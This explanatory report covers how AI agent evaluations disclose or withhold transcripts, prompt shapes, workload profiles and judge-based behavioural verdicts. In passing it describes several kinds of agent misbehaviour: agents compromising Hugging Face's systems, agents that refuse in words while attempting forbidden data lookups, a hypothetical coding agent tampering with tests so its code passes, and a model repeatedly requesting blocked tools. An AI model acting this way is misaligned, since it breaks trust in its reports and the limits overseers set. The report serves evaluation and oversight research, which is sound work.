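Some researchers withhold nearly everything without giving a reason. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested whether long descriptions of a scientific profession help an agent. On 60 bioinformatics problems, the agent solved 46.7% with the description and 56.7% without it. Kassis published the descriptions but not the harness, grading scripts, sampled questions, outputs or transcripts. The paper acknowledges that readers therefore can't independently audit its estimates, but its availability statement doesn't explain why the other materials were withheld.

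This matters because the benchmark forbids looking up the original datasets. Kassis used a keyword scan to find and disqualify runs in which the agent tried to, and warns that the scan can miss indirect searches or flag innocent text. Readers can't tell how often either happened. Kassis works for the company that created the descriptions, but the results were unfavourable to the descriptions, so bias towards the company is less of a worry.

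Even a full release would have gaps, because Kassis has complete transcripts for 412 of the 420 agent runs and didn't record the sampling settings the provider applied.

### Redaction, encryption and delay

The simplest compromise is to remove the sensitive parts, as *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) does by default. It leaves out passwords, access keys, cookies and unredacted request logs, or replaces them with hashes (digests of the files) and notes on what is missing. A reader who later obtains an original file can use the hash to check that it hasn't been altered. Hashes don't protect short data such as phone numbers well, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

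Readers also have to trust whoever chose what to cut, but if they know how many runs are missing, they can calculate how much those cuts could affect the score. Suppose the company with the 500-task evaluation withholds 20 transcripts that contain customers' code, and readers confirm 292 successes in the other 480. The score must be between 58.4% (292 of 500), if all the withheld runs failed, and 62.4% (312 of 500), if they all succeeded. If the company withheld all 500 transcripts, readers couldn't confirm anything.

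Encrypting transcripts helps prevent developers from accidentally training models on test answers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts its published logs and provides software to decrypt them, so web crawlers collect only scrambled data but anyone can still read the originals. Encryption doesn't prevent deliberate training, and it protects personal data or dangerous instructions only if the evaluator restricts who gets the key. Even then, one leaked key would expose every copy already in circulation.

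Evaluators can also delay release until a benchmark is out of use or a trade secret has lost its value, but the model may be shut down first. If someone had tested Claude Opus 4 on its snapshot date and published the transcripts a year later, readers would have had about a month to re-run the tests before Anthropic shut the model down. Publishing hashes of the transcripts at the start would at least let readers confirm that nobody had edited them during the delay. Delay doesn't help much with personal data, which can stay sensitive for decades.

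### Showing transcripts to a few people

If material isn't safe to publish even after redaction, an evaluator can give researchers access under an agreement, but someone has to vet them and keep the data secure. METR (2026), which handles confidential information from AI developers, uses six confidentiality levels to control who can know what.

Even an experienced organisation can expose private data by mistake. In May 2026, a bug made it possible to query METR's database through its public transcript viewer. The database held unpublished evaluation data and some sensitive model outputs that shouldn't have been there. An outside security researcher reported the flaw. Attackers had probed the same system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. It has since separated its public applications from its internal systems.

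A company can keep tighter control by having researchers inspect transcripts on its premises. The public then has to rely on the inspectors, who depend on the company for the records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters, a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

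METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, The Decoder reports.

### Who decides what evaluators can publish?

An outside evaluator who has seen the transcripts may still need the company's permission to describe them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that outside evaluators should have "editorial independence".

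In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. The companies were worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

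Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

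The replies do not settle what counts as confidential. Information about how a model works can be both a trade secret and evidence about its risks. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September also includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

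Three arrangements from 2026 had considerably different terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies couldn't veto the report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves or withdraw without public notice before approving its disclosure. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

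From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot study of its internal monitoring. The pilot produced a 61-page internal report for OpenAI (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises.

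In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

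| Arrangement | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | Non-public information about itself | METR can disclose them, but did so only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Sensitive information in the public summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

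In the July pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions, which doesn't match OpenAI's later description of its standard practice. Apollo's terms are better for readers, who will at least know when missing evidence weakens a conclusion, even though they won't be able to examine that evidence.

### Where logs are already public

Public logs are already common enough for researchers to study them in bulk. Besides the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, METR publishes some transcripts, and HELM, a repository of language model evaluations, releases results for individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that such releases come in different formats, so researchers have to convert them before comparing results.

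Some leaderboards require disclosure. In 2024, SWE-bench's maintainers began requiring entrants to submit a readable record of the steps behind their solutions. Such a rule applies only to entries on that leaderboard, so a company can still run the same public tasks itself, announce the score with a new product and keep every transcript private.

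## What can prompt shapes and workload profiles replace?

A prompt shape gives the structure of an agent's input, including the stopping rule and the slots whose content changes from task to task. A workload profile gives the mix of tasks and the resources the runs used. With both, another team can build a similar test using its own content, but can't find out what the original agent did.

Suppose an online furniture shop tests its customer service agent by having another language model play the customer. The agent completes 156 of 200 tasks, or 78%. The shop adapted the tasks from real complaints, so it won't publish the transcripts.

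### A prompt shape for the furniture shop

The shop could publish this outline of the agent's input, with named slots in curly brackets:

| Part, in order | Role | Content | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | System | Five tools | 1,400 |
| Fixed instructions | System | Tone, and when to ask for confirmation (text withheld) | 500 |
| {policy} | System | Rules on returns, refunds and deliveries | 3,900–4,100 |
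| {date} | System | Date of the conversation | 10 |
| {opening request} | User | The customer's first message | 20–120 |
| {agent output} | Assistant | A reply or a tool call | Up to 1,000 |
| {tool result} | Tool | A record from the shop's database | 50–600 |
| {customer reply} | User | The customer's next message | 5–150 |

After the opening request, each agent output leads to either a tool result or a customer reply, and the cycle repeats. The shape also includes a schema for each tool, which gives its name and the type of each input:

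- find_customer (email: text)
- get_order (order number: text)
- change_delivery (order number: text, new date: date)
- refund (order number: text, amount: number)
- hand_over (reason: text), which passes the customer to a person

The run stops when the simulated customer signals that it has finished, when the agent calls hand_over, or after 40 model calls or ten minutes.

The order of a prompt's parts can affect the cost, because a server can reuse stored work only up to the first difference between two prompts. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent called DeerFlow that took less than 1% of its input from the cache because its system prompt began with a timestamp. Removing the timestamp raised the share to about 30%. The furniture shop therefore puts the date after the long policy.

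*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions given to agents that approve insurance claims. Only the claim number in those instructions varied across the 48 runs counted for two Claude models. After the instructions, each request showed the current web page's address and title, up to 3,000 characters of its text, a numbered list of things to click or fill in, and the agent's recent actions. The agent could take at most 40 actions. The paper includes the wording as well, but the layout alone would work as a prompt shape.

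### A workload profile for the same test

The first half of the profile lists the settings. The shop ran 90 returns, 60 delivery changes, 30 billing disputes and 20 requests for refunds that its policy forbids. It ran 20 conversations at a time, with the limits given above. The second half describes the resources each run used:

| Per run | Median | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer messages | 6 | 11 | 17 |
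| Model calls | 13 | 26 | 40 |
| Tool calls | 7 | 16 | 28 |
| Input tokens | 101,000 | 254,000 | 474,000 |
| Output tokens | 1,950 | 3,900 | 6,000 |
| Time | 1.3 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Cost | $0.07 | $0.16 | $0.28 |

These numbers are invented, but the number of model calls is realistic. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 14.9 calls and a 95th percentile of 26 on τ-bench. The input token counts are based on an assumed first request of about 6,000 tokens that grows by 300 with each call. Since the harness resends everything, 13 calls use 13 × 6,000 + 300 × (13 × 12)/2, or about 101,000 tokens. The costs are calculated assuming that 85% of the input comes from the cache at $0.20 per million tokens, with new input at $2 and output at $10.

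A profile needs percentiles because a few long runs can dominate the mean. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers working with Claude Code and Codex. At list prices, the mean cost of a session was $9.70, about 16 times the median of $0.61, and the 99th percentile was $178.

### Running a comparable test

Another team could use the shop's shape and profile as follows:

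1. Write a policy of about 4,000 tokens for an invented shop, with the same kinds of rules.
2. Build a database of invented customers and orders, and five tools that take the same inputs.
3. Write 200 tasks in the same proportions, with opening requests of 20 to 120 tokens.
4. Check the tasks and the grader before running any agent. Kadu and colleagues do this with scripts. One script follows a correct route and has to pass, while others have a deliberate weakness and have to fail.
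5. Run about 20 tasks as a trial, and fix obvious mismatches, such as database records three times as long as the shop's.
6. Fix the tasks, grader and harness version, then run all 200 tasks under the shop's limits, 20 at a time.
7. Compare the new profile with the shop's before comparing the scores.

In the last step, the team shouldn't force every number to match. It chooses the task mix, limits and concurrency, but the turns, tokens and cost depend partly on the agent. If 24 of the team's runs take more than 26 model calls, compared with 10 of the shop's, the difference is probably not due to chance. The new tasks may be harder, or the agent may be less efficient. Cutting the long runs short would make the profiles match without showing which explanation is right.

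The shop could help by publishing a profile and score for a second agent, built on an open-weight model that anyone can run. The new team could then adjust its tasks until that agent performed about as it did for the shop. This would make the two tests closer in difficulty, though not necessarily for every agent.

The new test repeats the shop's conditions and load with different content, so it is a replication, and a score of 70% wouldn't show that the shop's 78% was wrong. The test is better suited to checking a claim about how two setups differ. If the shop says its agent refuses more forbidden refunds when it has to quote the policy first, the new team can use its own tasks to test the agent with and without that instruction.

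The profile also doesn't show whether the agent did the right thing. An agent that wrongly grants a refund after six model calls can use the same number of tokens as one that correctly refuses after six. Even a row of results for every run doesn't let readers check this. *AstronOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents on long tasks, comes with a public table of 150 runs. Readers can recompute its totals for outcomes, tokens and time, but they can't rebuild the tasks or run the scorer.

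### Traces without text in systems research

Researchers who design servers for language models also need realistic requests, but users' requests are private. They often work from a trace, a log of when each request arrived and how many tokens it contained. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) provides a trace of 6.12 billion requests over a year. It includes times, token counts, cached tokens and pseudonymous user IDs, but no text. Inputs became longer and outputs shorter during the year, so an old profile may not describe current use.

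Other researchers generate new requests that resemble the originals. *FineServe* (2026) describes a generator that draws arrival times and token lengths from statistical models fitted to real traffic and takes its prompt data from public datasets.

How well synthetic traffic can replace real traffic depends on which details the generator preserves. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two synthetic versions of ten minutes of traffic, or 30,000 requests, from Alibaba's cloud service, using each to estimate how many copies of a model the service would need to meet given speed targets. The real traffic needed 24. The version that matched only the overall request rate and length distribution gave an estimate of 12. The version that generated requests separately for each client gave 25. It was closer because a few heavy clients caused most of the bursts and shifts in length.

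The furniture shop should therefore break its profile down by task type. If nearly all its long conversations are billing disputes, a team could match the overall percentiles by making some conversations about returns long instead, but it would be running quite a different test. The ServeGen result might not apply exactly to agents, though, since the study didn't cover tool calls or prompt caching.

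Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) tested agent traffic in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*. On sessions they had recorded in full, the optimal concurrency was about half of what public traces without text had suggested, and throughput was 60%. However, the public traces came from different workloads, so the missing text may not be the main reason for the gap.

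Replaying recorded sessions is much more accurate than running the agent again. Wang and colleagues ran a coding agent twice on the same requests with a fixed random seed. The number of model calls per request differed between runs by 12.9 on average, although the average request took only 17 calls. When they replayed recorded sessions, the time per request was within 3% of the original on average. Gretz and colleagues found a similar contrast for input tokens. At the 95th percentile, replayed sessions used at most 1.18 times as many as the recording, while live re-runs used up to 4.98 times as many.

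Replay is this accurate because the agent no longer decides what to do. Wang and colleagues' software sends the recorded input and makes the server produce an output of the recorded length, or the exact recorded tokens. Instead of running the tools, it waits as long as each one originally took. This works well for testing a server, but it can't show whether the agent would solve the task again.

Replay also requires the private content. Gretz and colleagues' replay uses the full text of each request, and Wang and colleagues' replay uses token IDs, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into text. A team with only a workload profile has to run a live agent, so it should compare distributions over many runs and expect individual runs to differ several-fold.

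### When the missing words change the result

A server usually takes about the same time to process two texts of the same length, whatever they mean. But an agent acts on the meaning, so replacing one text with another can change the agent's score.

Kadu and colleagues found that adding one value to a notice can greatly change how often an agent succeeds. They asked Claude Opus 5 to book a clinic appointment, then changed the clinic's location after the agent had seen it. With no notice, the agent succeeded on none of 16 tasks. With a reminder to check and a link to the record, it succeeded on two. When the same notice also gave the new location, it succeeded on 15. The prompt shape "review notice, 30–60 tokens" could describe both notices. Part of the improvement may have come from the agent not needing to open another page, since it was limited to 48 actions.

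The wording of the task may matter too. In the insurance test, a policy limit changed before the agent approved the claim. The instructions told the agent to use the limit "as it stands when you approve". In all ten runs without any notice, Opus 5 checked the limit again and approved the right amount. The clinic instructions had no equivalent phrase. The researchers say the phrase may have encouraged checking, but they didn't test it separately, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

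A username or folder name could affect what an agent does. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents would choose Microsoft's Azure cloud service when the prompt didn't name a provider. The agent chose Azure, but the computer's username was "azureuser", which appeared in every file path the agent saw. The testers couldn't tell whether the name had influenced the choice. They also saw agents skip authentication and simplify error handling in folders with names like "poc", short for proof of concept.

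The operating system also affected the choice of technology. When Microsoft ran the same prompts on Linux and Windows with four models, several chose .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. The article gives no success rates or numbers of runs, so readers can't tell how large these effects are, but they are easy to guard against. Microsoft recommends using neutral folder names and publishing the operating system, tool versions, model and harness. A prompt shape that gave only the length of the folder's path would leave out the folder's name, which could affect the results.

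A prompt shape can also leave out text that the evaluators never saw. Kadu and colleagues reached the Claude models through a command-line tool that adds its own system prompt and tool definitions. They acknowledge that they never archived the added text, token usage or sampling settings, and that no one can recover them.

The hidden tools affected the models' behavior. In the insurance test, the researchers allowed a file reader for viewing screenshots and blocked a list of other tools. Claude Sonnet 5 still requested tools other than the file reader 338 times across 24 runs, including 182 requests for ListAgents. The archive doesn't show whether any of these requests succeeded. A team that sent the printed prompt directly to the model would therefore be testing something slightly different. Saving the first complete request, as Paixão and colleagues recommend, would have preserved the built-in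 instructions before an update could change them.

### Freeze records and replay classes

Evaluators can at least pin down the parts they don't publish. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, from May 2026, attaches a freeze record to each reported run. It contains:

- the version of the suite and a hash of the file that defines the task
- the software that chose the actions, and the model and server behind it
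- a hash of the prompt template, and the version of the parser that reads the model's output
- a digest or snapshot of the environment, and the exact version of any code the agent worked on
- the versions of the grader, the record format and the replay software
- the load conditions and the policy on random seeds

The prompt shape helps someone write a similar prompt, though many different prompts fit the same shape. The hash is no help in writing one, but it can confirm whether a prompt obtained later is the original. Publishing both takes almost no effort.

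The suite also assigns each family of tasks a replay class, which states how much of a run others can repeat:

| Class | What others can replay | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Summary statistics | Short browser tasks |
| R1 | The recorded events, with a fixed grader | Longer web tasks |
| R2 | The saved starting state, including the code, environment and grader | Coding tasks |

A workload profile is closest to R0. R2 is more useful for checking an agent's score, because another team can start a new run from the same state. R1 can leave out much of what happens in live use. Replaying the web tasks took about 6 milliseconds on average, compared with 7 seconds live, so a replay can't show how an agent copes with slow pages.

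The suite's results also give a reason to record the load. One experiment compared two methods of managing a set of web runs. The first discarded invalid or outdated results, and the second changed the number of simultaneous runs when the graders fell behind. The first method scored better in a clean environment, but the second did better under moderate stress. This reversal occurred in all 12 comparable combinations of server software, random seed and budget. The study was small, with two methods and one benchmark, but a reader who didn't know the load could easily have chosen the wrong method.

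### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

Few benchmark papers include this much detail. The 2026 audit by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi covered the eight agent benchmark papers mentioned earlier and four papers that introduced older, static benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions. Each paper got a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields. The table gives the averages.

| Field | What it covers | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
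|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Instructions, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, server software, sampling and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

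The harness field doesn't pull the agent average down, although the paper says it does. Based on the paper's own scores, the average would be 0.36 without that field. The gap comes from the cost, identity and failure fields.

A full workload profile would fill the cost field, where all eight agent papers scored zero. If they had all scored 1 there, their average would have risen from 0.38 to 0.58. A prompt shape would cover the tools and the stopping rule in the harness field, but full marks also require an environment digest, which all eight papers left out.

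A single auditor assigned the scores, and the paper says a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of them. Changing three scores by half a point each would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would remain. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. SWE-bench's original paper scored only 0.20, partly because it tested models without an agent harness. The audit therefore doesn't show how much companies disclose when they announce SWE-bench scores today.

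Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also provide a template that evaluation software can fill in automatically. It has fields for the harness version, tools, maximum steps, environment digest, costs and failures. It records input tokens only as a single total, so an evaluator would have to add fields for the percentiles.

### Can a shape or profile reveal private content?

A shape or profile can reveal some private content, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. The most obvious risk is text that is mistaken for structure. *TokTier* (2026) describes a public coding-agent trace that replaces everything the agent wrote with filler of the same length but keeps most of the prompts, commands, file paths and program output word for word. A file path can include a person's or client's name, which may be why *AstronOS* lists cleaning up its transcript paths as a step before any wider release.

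Tool names can also reveal private information. If the furniture shop had a tool called offer_discount_if_leaving, publishing the schema would show customers how to get a discount. The shop could rename the tool in the published version, but the new name might change how the other team's agent uses it.

Numbers are safer than text, but they can still expose individual runs. Suppose the shop reports a mean cost of $0.080 over 200 runs, then removes one run at a customer's request and reports $0.079 over the remaining 199. If those figures are exact, the missing run cost 200 × 0.080 − 199 × 0.079, or about $0.28. A reader who knows whose run it was learns that the conversation was one of the longest. Reporting a mean for a task type with only one run also exposes that run, because the mean is its cost.

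Timestamps carry a similar risk. For *TraceLab*, Zhu and colleagues removed the text of messages and tool results and replaced user names with pseudonyms, but kept the time of each event. The dataset covers only 43 developers, so a colleague who remembers when someone was working might be able to identify that person's sessions.

Cache figures depend on the content too, because the server reuses work only when the text matches. A very low figure suggests that the prompt starts with something that keeps changing, as DeerFlow's did. Xiang and colleagues left prompt caching out of their study because analysing it would have required access to the content of customers' requests.

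The furniture shop can reduce these risks by rounding its figures, giving ranges for lengths, merging small task types and leaving out exact times. Gretz and colleagues avoided them by running agents on public benchmarks, and released all 10,056 sessions with the full text of every request.

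## How far can published verdicts on behaviour be trusted?

A behavioural verdict records whether the furniture shop's agent granted a refund that the policy forbids, which a workload profile can't show. Someone at the shop reaches the verdict by reading each transcript or having a language model read it. Outsiders can't check that reading, so the verdict's usefulness depends on the information the shop publishes with it.

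### What a usable verdict contains

Suppose the company with the 500-task coding agent wants to report how often its agent tampered with tests. It could publish this record:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent changed or deleted an existing test so that its code would pass |
| Rule | Tampering counts even if the agent later undid it; adding new tests doesn't count |
| Evidence examined | All messages, tool calls and final code, but not the model's hidden reasoning |
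| Judge | A named model snapshot, its full prompt and the date |
| Labels | "Yes" for 40 runs and "no" for 460, listed by run beside each run's pass or fail |
| Failed or excluded runs | 20 runs crashed before the agent acted and got a "no"; none excluded |

A single figure, "the agent tampered with tests in 8% of runs", wouldn't tell readers how much the tampering affected the agent's score of 62%. If all 40 tampered runs were among the 310 successes, the agent fixed only 270 bugs without tampering, or 54%. If all 40 failed anyway, the tampering didn't affect the score. With a label for each run, readers can count how many of the tampered runs succeeded. They can also leave out the 20 crashed runs, which raises the tampering rate to 8.3%.

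### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A verdict can depend on which evidence the judge examines. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, mostly with requests for data that the agent shouldn't access. Each run got two verdicts. The text counted as safe if the agent's final message contained a refusal and none of the personal details planted in the data. The tool use counted as safe if the agent never attempted a forbidden call. Fixed rules produced both verdicts, so no judge model added noise.

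Masters and colleagues found in the released results that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text (20.6%) came from runs with forbidden tool calls. A verdict based only on the text would have rated all of these runs safe. They present this as a new analysis, but Cartagena and Teixeira had already made the combination of safe text and forbidden tool calls their main measure and named the benchmark after it.

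The 1,002 cases make up 20.6% of the responses with safe text and 5.8% of all 17,420 runs. They are attempts rather than leaks, because the tools were mock-ups and a call counted even when monitoring software blocked it. The text verdict covered only the message after the last tool call, so an agent could look up patient records and then decline to share them, which is still a forbidden lookup but less serious than handing the records over.

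A rate of zero wouldn't show that an agent was safe either, because, as Cartagena and Teixeira point out, an agent that never refuses can't contradict its own refusals. Changing a few sentences in the system prompt moved the share of runs without forbidden calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A verdict published without the prompt may therefore not apply to the same model in another product.

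### Where failed runs go

Cartagena and Teixeira disclose that they excluded 76 runs with errors. Masters and colleagues found no such count beside the headline score in any of the 50 code repositories they audited. They inspected a fixed version of each repository's code. Failures disappeared with no visible count in 31 repositories, silently changed the score in 11, and were logged somewhere other than beside the score in nine. These add up to 51 because one repository handles failures in two ways. The researchers chose the repositories deliberately rather than at random, so the audit covers widely used software, not every published evaluation.

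Judges can fail too, for example by giving a reply that the software can't parse. FastChat, which runs a well-known chatbot benchmark, removes such cases before averaging. Another tool, promptfoo, gives them a score of zero. Suppose a judge approves 72 of 100 responses, rejects 18 and gives 10 unreadable replies. Leaving out the unreadable replies gives a score of 80%, and counting them as failures gives 72%.

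When Masters and colleagues re-scored saved outputs under different reporting rules, the size of the effect depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | What they changed | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | How the software extracts the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether a missing fix counts as a failure | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp | Fixed rules or a model as grader | 4.2 |
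| τ-bench | Checking the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (data science contests) | What counts as a pass | 20.9 |

The largest effect comes from using two different standards. On MLE-Bench, 34.2% of submissions passed if they had to beat the median competitor, but 13.3% passed if they had to win a gold medal. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported as the "pass rate".

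In a SWE-bench comparison, two harnesses used the same GPT-4o snapshot, but SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 tasks and Agentless submitted none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if a missing fix counts as a failure, and by 13.3 if each harness is scored only on the tasks for which it submitted a fix. A company that publishes verdicts faces the same choice about runs in which the agent did too little to judge.

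### A list of what is missing

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with every evaluation. It combines the run records with the reporting rules and, for each reported number, a "drops manifest" that lists what the number leaves out. The manifest states which fields and runs the calculation used, which filters it applied, and what it merged or flattened. Software can automatically log which fields the calculation used. The publisher has to declare other losses, such as the order of events when a score ignores it, and readers have to trust those declarations.

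The manifest is most useful when the release is partial. It lists the withheld fields or runs, gives the reason, and identifies what was released as a full transcript, a redacted transcript, a restricted-access transcript, derived results or only metadata. The coding company might state in its manifest that it withheld all messages and tool results because they contain customers' code, and released a label, an outcome and a token count for all 500 runs. Readers could then recount the 40 runs labelled as tampering, but couldn't check whether those labels are correct.

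Masters and colleagues built cards for four existing partial releases. The card for *Mind the GAP* has the verdicts and the forbidden calls but not the full environment behind each tool. In the records from MAESTRO, a release covering teams of agents, failed runs used a median of 78,523 tokens and successful ones 11,586. MAESTRO's original reports gave only outcomes. The difference doesn't show that extra work causes failure, since hard tasks could lead to both. Masters and colleagues also found that most public agent releases preserve only final outputs, which wouldn't be enough for either analysis.

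A manifest can't stop a company from publishing only the verdicts that make its agent look good. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards don't prevent selective reporting.

### Checking a judge against people

Fixed rules can detect a forbidden tool call, but many behaviours are harder to define. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a judge for these. The evaluator first states the purpose of the analysis, organises the logs, reads some of them, and turns the question into signs that a reader could point to in the logs. The evaluator builds the judge only after these steps, then validates it against human labels before using the results.

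In one example, researchers investigated surprisingly low scores on a set of hacking tasks. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which found a few refusals but missed others because models refuse in many ways. The researchers therefore had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal.

To validate a judge, Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from every category it uses, from both passes and failures, and from uncertain cases. The sample must also include runs the judge didn't flag, or nobody will find the cases it missed. People then label the sample, ideally without seeing the judge's labels or knowing what result the evaluator expects. One careful person is enough for an objective question, such as whether a command failed. Several people should label subjective qualities, such as harmfulness,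 because they will often disagree.

In the refusal example, the judge's labels matched the human ones in 99.0% of cases across the four categories, but one researcher did all the human labelling. The team also refined a definition after reviewing these results and then compared the judge with the same labels again, which is an easier test than a fresh sample. The guide names GPT-5 as the judge but attributes the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so readers can't be sure which model the 99.0% describes.

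Good agreement in one study doesn't guarantee it in another. In the airline study described earlier, the researchers rejected about a third of GPT-5's flags.

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it does not flag. Sensitivity is easy to overestimate when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 21 of the coding company's 40 flagged runs are real cases, and the judge missed five more among the 460 unflagged runs. Its sensitivity is 21 out of 26, or about 80%. If people check all 40 flagged runs and a random 40 of the others, they have a 63% chance of finding none of the five missed cases and concluding that the judge misses nothing.

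### Judges change too

Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole setup again whenever the judge model changes. A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges on four datasets of human or reference judgements. Of the steps up in size among Qwen3 models, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement, and none of the updates from MiniMax M2 to M2.7 did.

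Adjusting old results for a new judge isn't always possible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first testing the new judge on a fixed set of cases. If it is stricter by a constant amount, the evaluator can subtract the difference. If it ranks the cases in a different order, the evaluator must rescore the old runs, which requires the transcripts. If it can no longer tell good cases from bad ones, the evaluator shouldn't use it.

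A hosted judge can also change without notice, which can look like a change in the agent. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two with "anchors", a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. The evaluator keeps sending the anchors to the judge during the evaluation. A change in the agent doesn't affect the anchors, so if the judge starts to score them differently, the judge must have changed.

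Anchors can't reveal every problem, because a judge can become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when a fixed judge stops agreeing with people because the cases have changed. For example, a judge that learned to recognise tampering from prompts about deleted tests might miss an agent that rewrites the test settings instead. Its scores on the old anchors would stay the same, so the evaluator also needs people to label some of the new transcripts.

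*Transect*, a transcript analysis package from the UK AI Security Institute, can record each judgement, including which models judged the case, what each one answered and whether a later check changed the label. In the *Transect* paper, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) explain that an independent evaluator can re-examine these stored results without rerunning the judge, whereas a new run may produce different labels. They also warn that agreement between judges doesn't show they are right. Yang and colleagues found that asking a judge repeatedly and combining its answers adds little when the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

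### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the overall rate, though not the label of any particular run. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The runs that a judge flags are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

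observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The coding company's judge flagged 40 of 500 runs, or 8%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1), or 0.04 / 0.76, which is about 5.3%, or 26 runs. The judge catches about 21 of these and misses five, and it wrongly flags about 19 of the 474 clean runs. Nearly half its flags are therefore false alarms, because clean runs far outnumber real cases.

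The corrected figure is less certain than it looks because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If the company measured them on 50 known cases of tampering and 200 clean runs, the method from Lee and colleagues would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 10%. Most of the uncertainty from the human labels comes from the specificity, so labelling more clean runs would help more than finding more cases of tampering. If the judge had flagged only 3% of runs, the formula would give −1.3%, because a judge that wrongly flags 4% of clean runs can't measure behaviour that rare.

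### A judge that reads one version better than another

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the behaviour becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A new agent version can change either one.

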